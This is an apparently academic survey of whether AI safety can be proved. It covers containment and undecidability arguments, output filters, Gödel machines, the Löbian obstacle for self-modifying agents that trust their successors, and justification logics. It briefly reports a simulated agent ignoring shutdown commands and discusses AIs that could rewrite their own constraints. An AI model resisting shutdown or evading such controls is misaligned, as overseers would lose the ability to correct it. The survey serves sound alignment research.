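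The proof also assumes that containing a program requires predicting what it will do. In the two-line program, harm is a labelled instruction, so a supervisor could run the program one step at a time and stop it before the second line, without needing to know in advance whether M would stop. Real harm isn't labelled, so a supervisor would have to recognise it in ordinary actions, such as sending an email or ordering a chemical, and that may again require predicting their consequences.

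Some people object that real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle check all their possible states. This is true, but a computer with a megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 states, and checking them all would take a vastly larger computer. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the problem becomes undecidable again if the guarantee has to cover finite hardware of every size. This follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true.

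### Arguments about complete control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, asks how humanity could remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger needs a workout. Cars between these extremes interpret the order sensibly, by pulling over when it is safe or by finding a rest stop. Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives both complete safety and complete control.

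He argues against explicit control by imagining that someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!", which it disobeys if it obeys and obeys if it disobeys. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but no human employee can either, and a machine that did nothing on hearing the order would not hurt anyone. He objects to delegated control on the grounds that people would no longer be in charge, and that an AI serving what an improved humanity would want would not be serving us. This is a serious objection to one proposed goal, but it does not affect whether someone could prove that an AI will pursue a given goal.

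Yampolskiy also quotes another author's theorem that the "global control problem" has no solution. The proof begins with an advanced AI that somebody has already proved safe and secure. Someone else then removes the program's safeguards and distributes the result widely. The argument gives good reason to worry about a world with many builders, but it assumes that a particular AI could be proved safe.

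Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and having it meet safety requirements in every scenario. The paper collects five constraints, mostly from other people's work.

| Constraint | Main support | What the support establishes, if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the order to disobey | No machine can carry out every order |
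| Indeterminacy | Hume's gap between facts and values, and doubts that any code captures morality | Fixed ethical rules will miss some cases |
| Incorrigibility | The independence of intelligence from good goals, and a simulated agent that ignored shutdown commands | Some capable AIs will resist correction |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | A consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness |
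| Incomputability | The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues | No procedure correctly judges every program |

Together these make a strong case against complete control, but nothing in the last column shows that every capable AI is unsafe or that no particular one can be proved safe. Under the Vingean principle, trusting a Friendly AI should not require predicting everything it does. Instead of complete control, Haider recommends managing risk by monitoring systems as they run and by using formal verification, even though it cannot guarantee perfection.

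### Particular programs

The undecidability theorem implies that every checker fails to judge at least one program correctly. It does not show that every capable and Friendly program lacks a proof of Friendliness, which would be necessary to rule out a provably Friendly AI.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this reply with an analogy. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers need to predict the behavior only of the programs they mean to run, and they can write those programs so that their behavior is easier to prove.

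For example, suppose a hospital pump delivers a drug in doses requested by some other program M:

```
repeat every hour:
    let d be the dose that M requests
    if d is more than 5, set d to 5
    deliver d millilitres
```

This program never delivers more than 5 millilitres in an hour. When it reaches the last line, d is at most 5, because the line before sets any larger value to 5. This proof covers infinitely many possible requests and works for every M, including programs whose behavior nobody can predict. If M runs forever without requesting a dose, the pump delivers nothing.

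A system's safety can be decidable even if a question about one part of the system is undecidable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, unpredictable behavior can still stay within proven limits.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but deny that these could include a superintelligence, because it would be written in a language able to express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But the pump program could be written in such a language too. CSER answers that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The pump example shows that they may not need to, provided the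 harm they want to exclude does not depend on what those subroutines do.

Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to people who call Friendly AI impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, he points out that this is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He adds that humans are also minds, and some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. An AI that can rewrite its goals may have no more reason to do so than Gandhi has to take the pill.

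Yudkowsky also said that a proof of impossibility would have to show one of two things. One is that no AI can modify itself while its way of deciding remains knowably stable, with a low total chance of failure over many rounds. The other is that no AI's decisions can be knowably tied to the results its programmers intend as its model of the world changes. None of the halting arguments shows either. But his answer only rebuts the claim of impossibility, because nobody has shown that a nice human would stay nice through a billion changes to their own brain.

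### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accept that the halting argument leaves room for predicting particular systems. They therefore offer another, less formal argument that aims to rule out a prediction algorithm for any single highly intelligent system:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
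2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of deliberations that affect whether it acts safely.
3. So no such algorithm can exist.

The first premise rests on intuition, as they admit. An agent's decision depends on how it weighs its reasons, and they think the only way to learn the result is to do the weighing. The second premise depends on the algorithm being simpler than the agent, because a sufficiently intelligent agent could then run it.

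They consider an AI that can't run the algorithm on itself, and an algorithm that is more complex than the AI but not intelligent, and find neither promising. They concede that the argument does not rule out predicting that an AI will probably be safe, since people often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. But they would still want a proven margin of error, and they doubt that anyone can supply one for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

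The first premise seems too strong even for predictions made with certainty. Suppose a chess program chooses its moves from a list of legal ones. Before it starts searching, it could prove that its next move will be legal without being able to predict which move it will choose. A safety proof needs only this kind of knowledge. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could correctly reply that the chess program never deliberates about legality. Designers might hope to exclude catastrophic actions from an AI's deliberation in the same way, but this may not be possible for an AI that is Friendly because it judges well what is good for people. Its safety would depend on the weighing of reasons that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no algorithm can shortcut.

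### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, try to turn the reply into a design method. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, so they propose that designers start with a finite set of models and operations proven to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This would give an unlimited number of AIs with the property.

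The method assumes a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and determines whether the output is acceptable. It also requires the AI always to stop, because otherwise there may be no output to judge. An ordinary feed-forward neural network meets this requirement, since it performs a fixed number of steps. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, so whether its outputs are all acceptable is decidable. But a 32-by-32 greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel would require 2^8192 tests, or about 10^2466, which is too many to run.

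Ensuring that a system halts does not always make its other properties decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues say. For any program M, consider a second program that takes a number n and runs M for n steps. It gives a harmful output if M has stopped by then and a harmless one otherwise. This second program always stops, but deciding whether it gives a harmful output for some n would require deciding whether M ever stops, which is the halting problem. The neural network does not have this problem because its input has a fixed size.

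Their other proposal is a filter, which does not need that limit. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with a fixed one that the judge accepts. If the AI would have produced only acceptable outputs, the filter slows it down but changes nothing else. So if a program can judge a property one output at a time, designers can prove that an AI with that property has it, without making the AI less capable. This answers the claim about restricted classes better than the general point about quantifiers does.

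Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty then moves to the judge. In the hospital, each dose of 5 millilitres might be acceptable, but a week of them would kill the patient. Agents raise the same problem because they run a model repeatedly and act on the results. Each run may stop and produce an acceptable output, but the loop may never stop, and nobody has judged the sequence as a whole. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They say this would only make it possible to check alignment, and that the same methods could produce an AI that is provably misaligned.

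### Capability, learning and successors

No one has written a program that can judge friendliness. Whether a plan is good for people depends on its consequences in the world, which cannot be determined from the plan's text alone. An AI that always gave the filter's fixed output might be provably harmless, but it would be no more Friendly than a program that switches itself off. It may therefore be that no program people can prove Friendly is capable enough to matter, but computability theory does not show this.

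Computability theory does show that some loss of ability is unavoidable, at least under strict definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and argues that a system that is both safe and trusted to be safe cannot match humans at every task. For example, a program could ask the system whether that program will stop, then do the opposite of what the system predicts, or stop if the system declines to answer. A safe system has to decline, so a person who trusts it can work out that the program stops, while the system cannot say so. This example involves only one contrived question, and it gives no reason to expect a provably safe AI to be bad at medicine or engineering.

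Learned systems are a more practical worry. CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, but this applies to programs that people write. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and nothing in that process favors networks that can be proved safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work showing that language models with external memory can simulate any Turing machine. Builders would then have to show that such a system's harmful behavior does not depend on arbitrary computations, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know of no promising way to do so. Designers could put a filter around a learned system, but existing filters of this kind are also learned, so they offer no proof either.

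An agent that has to judge successors faces the general problem again. Designers can limit themselves to programs they understand, but an agent willing to consider any program needs a method that works for all programs, and no such method exists. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a safety certificate stays valid only for systems that stop evolving, and that appointing a supervisor for a changing system leads to a regress, because the supervisor also needs a supervisor.

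An agent could avoid judging arbitrary programs by accepting only successors that come with a proof of safety, which it would check. It would miss some good successors, and it would need a reason to believe that the formal system behind the proofs is sound.

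## Why an agent cannot prove that its successor's proofs are sound

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that changes its own program only after proving that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can express statements about itself. The Gödel machine exists only on paper, unlike the later Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its changes instead of proving anything about them. Schmidhuber's detailed design depends at one point on something the machine can't prove.

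### The Gödel machine

The machine divides its time between two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's lifetime. The search program produces pairs, each made up of a possible replacement program and a proof, until it proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

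utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of continuing with the present program

The machine then runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of its software, including the search program.

According to Schmidhuber's main theorem, every change the machine makes in this way is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The machine therefore does not take a small improvement now that would make it miss a larger one later. If it continues with its present program, it also continues searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of anything better it would find later. Suppose that switching now would give a lifetime reward of 120, and that another hour of searching would turn up a replacement worth 150. Continuing is then worth 150, so the target theorem for the first replacement is false.

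Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to later changes. A proof that a change is useful must account for all the further changes it leads to, so the machine needs no separate proof about how it will improve its methods of improvement.

The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It holds even for a machine that never proves a target theorem and so never changes. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that someone could construct environments in which it never proves one. He thinks this should not worry us, because humans could not do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt a part because it did well in tests, without proof that it is better.

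Consistency is also too weak an assumption. The small system with the axiom 1 + 1 = 1 was consistent and still proved something false. If one of the Gödel machine's axioms misdescribes its hardware, the machine might prove that a ruinous rewrite is an improvement without contradicting itself. The theorem is reassuring only if everything the axioms imply about utility is true.

Schmidhuber lets the machine rewrite nearly everything. It can add theorems to its axioms to save time, or change its utility function if the change is an improvement according to the old one. If the best thing it can do is press a lever forever, it may delete the search program. *2006* (2007), a retrospective on 75 years of AI research, repeats that even a rewrite that destroys the search program can be globally optimal.

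It is less clear whether the machine could approve a new proof checker that it would keep using. Suppose the new checker accepts the same proofs as the old one but works twice as fast. The machine may well be able to prove this, because it is a fact about two programs. Schmidhuber gives a similar example and thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the search is worth the few resources it takes. If the saved time goes straight into the machine's work in the world, he may be right. But a faster checker is mainly useful for approving further rewrites sooner, and the machine has no reason to speed those up unless it expects them to be good. To expect that, it would have to know that a target theorem is true whenever its axioms prove it.

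Schmidhuber's theorem cannot supply this knowledge. He proves it from outside the machine, assuming that the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

### Deep Blue's programmers

A machine could avoid the difficulty by working out and checking every later rewrite in advance. The Vingean principle rules this out by requiring that an agent be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict.

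In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves, because otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They still had good reason to expect it to play well, because they knew that it searched possible continuations and chose moves that led towards winning positions.

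Properties "tile" when each agent chooses to preserve them in its successor, so that they repeat like identical tiles across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that for agents that reason by proof, trusting a later agent means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. An agent can always check a proof that its successor shows it. The problem is harder when the parent, like Deep Blue's programmers, has to approve the successor before it has found any proofs.

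### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let S be Peano arithmetic or any stronger formal system whose axioms a machine can list, and let □φ mean that S proves φ. Three facts about S, called the derivability conditions, are enough for everything that follows:

- (a) If S proves φ, then S proves □φ.
- (b) S proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- (c) S proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition (a) holds because checking a proof is a calculation, and S can carry out calculations. Condition (b) means that S can prove that a proof of "if φ then χ" and a proof of φ can be combined into a proof of χ. Condition (c) means that S can prove condition (a).

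The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel found a general method for constructing such sentences. For any φ, the method gives a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ. Suppose that S does prove □φ → φ. Then S also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the way we chose ψ.
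2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by condition (a) and line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by condition (b) and line 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by condition (b) and line 3.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition (c).
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 7.
9. □ψ, by condition (a) and line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is the false statement 0 = 1. S is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1, which is the same as □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If S proved this implication, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

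Löb's theorem extends this to every other statement. S proves □φ → φ only where it is useless, because S could prove φ anyway.

The proof assumes so little about S that the obstacle is hard to avoid by choosing a different system of the same kind. Later proposals change what it means for the agent to accept a statement. The logician Nik Weaver replaces truth with a weaker notion he calls assertibility. Others replace proof with probability, and Demski and colleagues note that Stuart Armstrong found that the obstacle does not apply to probability.

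### The obstacle

Suppose an agent operates the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the river does not flood the town. It reasons in the system S and takes an action b only if it has proved b → G, meaning that if it does b, the town does not flood. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, also reasons in S, and will choose gate settings after observing future rainfall. Handing over is an action, so the agent must first prove that if it hands over, G holds.

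The natural proof goes like this:

1. If the successor chooses setting b, then it has proved that b keeps the town dry. In symbols, □(b → G).
2. If S proves that b keeps the town dry, then b does keep the town dry. In symbols, □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. So whichever setting the successor chooses, the town stays dry.

The parent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove it for a given setting only if S already proves that the setting keeps the town dry. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

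Step 2 would not be much easier for the parent to prove than b → G itself, because the ten lines above turn any proof of step 2 into a proof of b → G with a little routine work. If the gate has 100 settings, the parent would in effect have to establish in advance which ones keep the town dry, and a parent that could do this would hardly need the successor. If S is sound, it cannot prove step 2 for any setting that floods the town, but the parent needs the general claim because it does not know which settings the successor will choose.

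The same obstacle arises if the agent stays as it is. Suppose it wants to wait until tomorrow, thinking in the meantime, and then act on whatever it has proved. Waiting is also an action, and to show that it leads to G, the agent needs step 2 for its own future proofs. This problem does not appear in traditional models of rational choice, because they describe an agent that stands outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. One change is that it must reason about itself, including tomorrow's version of itself, as it would about any other physical thing.

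The successor's proofs may still be correct. If S is sound, every setting the successor proves safe is safe, and an outsider who believes that S is sound can easily see this. The parent cannot use this fact because it acts only on what S proves.

### Three generations

A parent can trust its successor if the parent reasons in a stronger system than the successor does. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom that if S₀ proves φ, then φ is true. Let S₂ be S₁ plus the corresponding axioms about S₁. All three systems are sound if Peano arithmetic is.

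| Agent | System it uses | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | S₂ | Those that act on proofs in S₁ or S₀ |
| Parent | S₁ | Those that act on proofs in S₀ |
| Child | S₀ | Only those that use something weaker than Peano arithmetic |

The grandparent knows that the parent will choose b only if S₁ proves b → G. One of the extra axioms of S₂ is that if S₁ proves b → G, then b → G is true, so the grandparent concludes that the town will stay dry. The parent reasons the same way about the child, with S₀ in place of S₁. Building the child is one of the parent's actions that the grandparent already trusts, so the grandparent does not need to examine the child separately.

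The child has no axiom stating that S₀ is sound, so it can't approve an exact copy of itself. It can still choose gate settings as well as its ancestors could, as long as it can prove what it needs to. It can also prove less mathematics than its parent, since it has lost the ability to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Builders could get more generations by starting with a higher system, such as S₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which is defined in the same way and whose axioms a short program could list. An AI that started there might never run out of levels in practice. But every rewrite uses up a level, even a correction to one line of code, so the agent's proof system gets weaker while the agent is supposed to be getting smarter. Adding an infinite level at the top does not help. An agent using a system that contains all the others can prove each of them sound, but its successor must use a particular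 one, such as S₅₀, which leaves only fifty more generations.

### Two endless sequences

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways for a chain of successors to continue forever. In their abstract, reproduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they present these as technical methods and concede that the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are "only partially addressed". A simplified version of each method is enough to show what is wrong with it.

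One method makes each agent's trust in the next depend on a condition that it can check. Take the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Every proof of a contradiction from these axioms, if there are any, has a number that encodes it. Now define a sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each Tₙ is Peano arithmetic together with this assumption:

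If n does not encode a contradiction in set theory, then everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

An agent that uses T₇ can check that 7 does not encode a contradiction, conclude that T₈ is sound, and approve a successor that uses T₈. That successor checks 8 and approves one that uses T₉. If set theory is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, every check succeeds and the sequence never ends. No agent has to use a system that is obviously weaker than its parent's.

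If some number did encode a contradiction in set theory, the assumption in that system would add nothing to plain Peano arithmetic, and the sequence would stop there, like the child in the table. The systems are consistent because none of them can prove that this never happens. In fact, an argument like Löb's shows that every one of them proves it will happen. Each agent in the sequence therefore believes that set theory contains a contradiction and that the chain of trust will end at some unknown later point.

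That is a poor basis for trust, since the agents accept their successors only through a system that proves a falsehood. But an agent like this can still be relied on when it proves that something checkable will never happen. Suppose it proves that the dam will never fail, and a calculation could check the claim for any given day. If the dam did fail on some day, Peano arithmetic could verify this, and the system would contradict itself. Since the system is consistent, the claim is true. The agent is much less reliable about things that are supposed to happen eventually.

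The other method, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system, T. T is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some unspecified whole number. Its extra axioms state that, for every formula φ, if κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. An agent thus trusts what its successor proves about κ, but only with κ replaced by κ − 1.

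Suppose each agent at the dam acts only if it has proved that there will be no flood for κ days, starting today. The parent wants to hand over tomorrow, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that there will be no flood for κ days, starting tomorrow.
2. If κ is greater than 0, there will therefore be no flood for κ − 1 days, starting tomorrow.
3. There will be no flood today, which the parent has checked for itself.
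4. So there will be no flood for κ days, starting today. If κ is 0, this is true automatically, because it covers no days.

The successor can repeat the argument about its own successor, in the same system, and so can every later agent.

We can check from outside that T proves nothing false. If κ is 0, the extra axioms do nothing, so T is as sound as Peano arithmetic. Since what T proves is true when κ is 0, the extra axioms are true when κ is 1, then when κ is 2, and so on for every number. It follows that there will be no flood for any number of days, and so there will never be one. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because it can prove only that there will be no flood for κ days, and it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If the builders added that as an axiom and let the agents rely on it in judging each other, Löb's theorem would apply again.

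So the agent reasons as if its trust might run out after some number of generations, although nothing in the world corresponds to that number. The agent also cannot use this method to show that a successor will get something done, because whatever T proves has to be true when κ is 0, and in that case the agent does not trust its successor at all. It can rely on a successor to keep the town dry for κ days, but not to finish building the dam.

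### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button, at any time. There is an agent for each day, and each one waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button. Otherwise, it presses the button itself.

Suppose also that each agent can prove that whatever the next one proves is true. Monday's agent reasons that if Tuesday's agent presses the button, the goal is achieved. If Tuesday's agent does not press it, it must have proved that a later agent will, and what it proves is true. Either way, some agent presses the button after Monday, so Monday's agent waits. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so no agent ever presses the button.

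This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. Every agent follows its rule correctly, yet proves something false. This is less surprising if all the agents use a single system that proves its own soundness, because by Löb's theorem that system proves everything. But the endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … is consistent, and its agents make the same mistake. Each one trusts the next, so it waits. None of them runs into a contradiction, because each believes that the sequence of agents trusting their successors will eventually end with one that presses the button.

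A deadline removes the problem in this sequence. If someone must press the button by day 30, the agent on day 30 cannot prove that a later agent will do it in time, so it presses the button itself. A calculation could check the claim that someone will press the button by day 30, and a consistent system gets such claims right. Fallenstein's agents do not procrastinate even without a deadline. To delay, they would have to prove that the button will be pressed even if κ is 0, when they have no trust in the next agent, so the first of them presses it.

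The paradox makes the obstacle look less like an accident of formal logic. If each agent in a chain relies only on the next, the chain may have nothing to support it. A good theory of justification would have to let an agent rely on its successor but rule out chains in which every agent relies only on its successor.

### Assuming soundness without proving it

According to one proposal, an agent should not try to prove that its logic is sound, because no reasoner does. Suppose a chess program's list of rules leaves out castling. The program may reason flawlessly from the list and still give wrong answers about real games. Whether its conclusions are true depends on how its symbols correspond to the world, which deduction with the symbols cannot establish.

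The proposal is that every agent assumes its logic L is sound whenever it acts on a conclusion, and that this assumption belongs outside L. The agent then has the same reason to accept a proof in L from anyone else, including its successor, as it has to accept its own. If the conclusions turn out wrong, the agent learns from experience that it should change its logic or its interpretation of the symbols.

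Critics of the proposal ask how the agent uses the assumption. If the assumption doesn't affect the agent's decisions, the agent is the one in the original paper, and it still refuses to hand over. If it does affect them, the agent is in effect reasoning in a stronger system, L′, which consists of L and the claim that L is sound. The agent can then approve a successor that acts on proofs in L. But a successor that makes the same assumption as its parent also reasons in L′, and the parent has assumed nothing about L′. This repeats the step from S₀ to S₁. The agent could try to assume that L combined with this very assumption is sound, but then its system would assert its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything.

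The proposer answers that the parent needs to trust only the successor's proofs in L, whatever else the successor assumes. This works when the successor gives advice. A parent that believes L is sound can act on proofs found by a faster machine, whether or not that machine has beliefs. Trusting only the proofs in L is not enough when the successor takes over the job. If the successor acts only on proofs in L, it cannot approve a successor like itself, because L does not prove that L is sound. If it also acts on the further assumption, its parent has no reason to trust those decisions.

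The two sides partly disagree about the word "trust". The proposer objected that a definition under which no agent can trust itself must be a bad one, since people trust their own reasoning every day. The critic wanted to know whether an agent could hand over an important task, and later conceded that he had been too stubborn about a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. The proposer also made a fair point about the 2013 result, which concerns agents that must prove everything they rely on. People rely on reasoning they have not proved sound, and an AI could too. But its designers would need to specify when it may do so, and the proposal gives no rule for this.

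A rule can let agents build successors without proving that L is sound. Under this rule, an agent may take an action if L proves that the action is safe. It may also build a successor if L proves that building it is harmless and that the successor will follow the same rule. Whether a program follows a rule is a fact about the program, so a parent may be able to prove it without proving anything about the soundness of L. If L is sound, no agent in any generation does anything unsafe.

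The builders could know this if they had good reason to believe that L is sound. The agents could not prove it, and would follow the rule only because their builders wrote it into them. They could not replace L with a better logic, since a successor that used one would follow a different rule. A highly intelligent agent might find a way to change the rule, so the builders would want agents that had their own reason to keep it.

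## Logics that state their reasons or limit their self-trust

An agent that asks why it should trust its own logic runs into an old philosophical problem, the regress of justification. A critic can ask for a reason for any belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. The reasons either stop at something that has no further support, return to an earlier reason, or never end. Foundationalists accept the first option, coherentists a version of the second, and infinitists the third.

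Agents that reason by proof face the same options. The child in the three-generation chain stops at Peano arithmetic, whose soundness it cannot prove. A system that asserts its own soundness reasons in a circle, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything. The agents that never press the button rely on an endless chain. Logicians have tried to improve on these options by changing what an agent claims about its own reasoning, usually by making the claim more specific or weaker.

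### Examining a mind with the same mind

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky answers the regress by arguing that people should never stop examining their assumptions, but have to examine them with the minds they already have. Someone who wonders whether to trust the preference for simple theories can look at how well it has worked and whether the universe seems like a place where it would work, but doing so uses the preference itself. Yudkowsky accepts that some justifications are circular in this way, but rejects any assumption that nobody may question.

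He then has to distinguish these loops from ordinary circular arguments. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing connects it to helium, so it could be right only by coincidence. A human brain is connected to the things it reasons about, because natural selection would have eliminated brains that reasoned very badly.

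The essay also describes minds whose loops go wrong because they believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep a rule that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own standard is a reason to keep it. Even sensible reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. A reasoner who thinks the maker of the urn picked the proportion of red balls at random will give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. One who thinks the urn started with ten balls of each colour will say 7/11.

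Yudkowsky relies on common sense to distinguish a good loop from a bad one. That may be enough for people, but the designers of a machine would have to write the distinction down. They could not appeal to natural selection either, although they might appeal to how they built or trained the machine.

*Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, a LessWrong post, objects that a computational account of knowledge leaves out what states such as pain are like from the inside. An AI that looks for the simplest mechanism behind its data can discover that one state causes another. But the post argues that its programmers would have to tell it that a certain state is pain, and that the AI could not correct them if their theory of the mind were false. A commenter called this objection a category error, like complaining that the theory of circuit design does not account for the parts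 of a computer program.

That reply seems too quick. If what is good for people depends on what they experience, an AI with a wrong theory of experience could have flawless reasons for building a successor that serves the wrong goal. But this would be a fault in the specification that no change of logic would fix, and it is separate from the problem of whether the AI may rely on its successor's proofs.

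### Proofs with names

The formula □φ means only that some proof of φ exists. In the logic of proofs, LP, developed by the logician Sergei Artemov, proofs have names, and the formula t:F means that t is a proof of F.

LP answers a question that Gödel left open in 1933. He had written down a calculus of provability, now known as S4, in which □F → F holds for every F. This calculus cannot describe provability in a system like Peano arithmetic, because the system would have to prove its own soundness. In *On Two Models of Provability*, Artemov (2012) explains that work on the problem produced two complementary logics, LP and GL. GL describes the usual operator □ and includes Löb's theorem. In an earlier paper, *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics*, Artemov showed that erasing the names of the proofs from LP leaves Gödel's calculus.

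LP adds four kinds of axiom to ordinary propositional logic:

- Application: s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)
- Proof checking: t:F → !t:(t:F)
- Sum: s:F → (s+t):F, and t:F → (s+t):F
- Explicit reflection: t:F → F

If s names a proof of "if F then G" and t names a proof of F, then s·t names the resulting proof of G. The term !t names a record of checking t, which proves that t is a proof of F. The term s+t names the two proofs put together. Every axiom also has a constant that names its proof.

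Explicit reflection looks like the step that the parent at the dam could not take, but Peano arithmetic can prove it for each particular t. Suppose t is a number, and a machine decodes it and checks whether it is a proof of F. There are two possibilities:

1. The number encodes a proof of F. Peano arithmetic then proves F, so it also proves "if t is a proof of F, then F".
2. The number does not encode a proof of F. Peano arithmetic can carry out the check and prove that t is not a proof of F, so "if t is a proof of F, then F" holds automatically.

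Peano arithmetic therefore proves the formula for each number t. It need not prove the single statement that if any number encodes a proof of F, then F is true. That statement is □F → F, which by Löb's theorem is provable only if F is. The proof for each t depends on the result of checking whether t encodes a proof of F. If F is false, every check fails, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they all will.

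In the dam example, LP would help a parent that already had the successor's proof t. But to hand over control, the parent needs a guarantee that covers every proof the successor might produce, which is the general statement again.

The parent could instead let the successor search for proofs but check each one itself before anyone moves a gate. This is safe if the parent's logic is sound, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the parent never really hands over control, because it has to be present for every action, and some proofs may be too long to check in time.

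Named reasons still help to track why an agent believes something. Artemov, Fitting and Studer (2011), in *Justification Logic*, extend the idea from proofs to reasons in general, and illustrate it with an example from Goldman and Kripke. A woman drives through a neighbourhood full of papier-mâché barns, none of them red, and sees a real red barn. Her impression that it is a barn does not give her knowledge, because a fake would have looked the same. But she does know that it is a red barn, which implies that it is a barn, so she seems both to know and not to know that it is a barn.

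Let u be her reason for believing it is a barn, v her reason for believing it is a red barn, and a her reason for believing the logical truth that red barns are barns. The application axiom gives her a·v as a second reason to believe it is a barn. She knows it is a barn for the reason a·v but not for the reason u. An operator that records only whether she knows would lose this difference. An agent that recorded its reasons could identify which conclusions to withdraw when a reason turned out to be bad. But ordinary reasons, unlike proofs, can support false beliefs, so a logic for them cannot include explicit reflection as a general axiom.

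### Assertible instead of true

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), written after a MIRI workshop that December, Weaver keeps the general claim about all proofs but weakens its conclusion.

Weaver considers a machine that may take an action only once it has verified a certain sentence F. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved F. The machine can then conclude that F is provable, but not that F is true. It still has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

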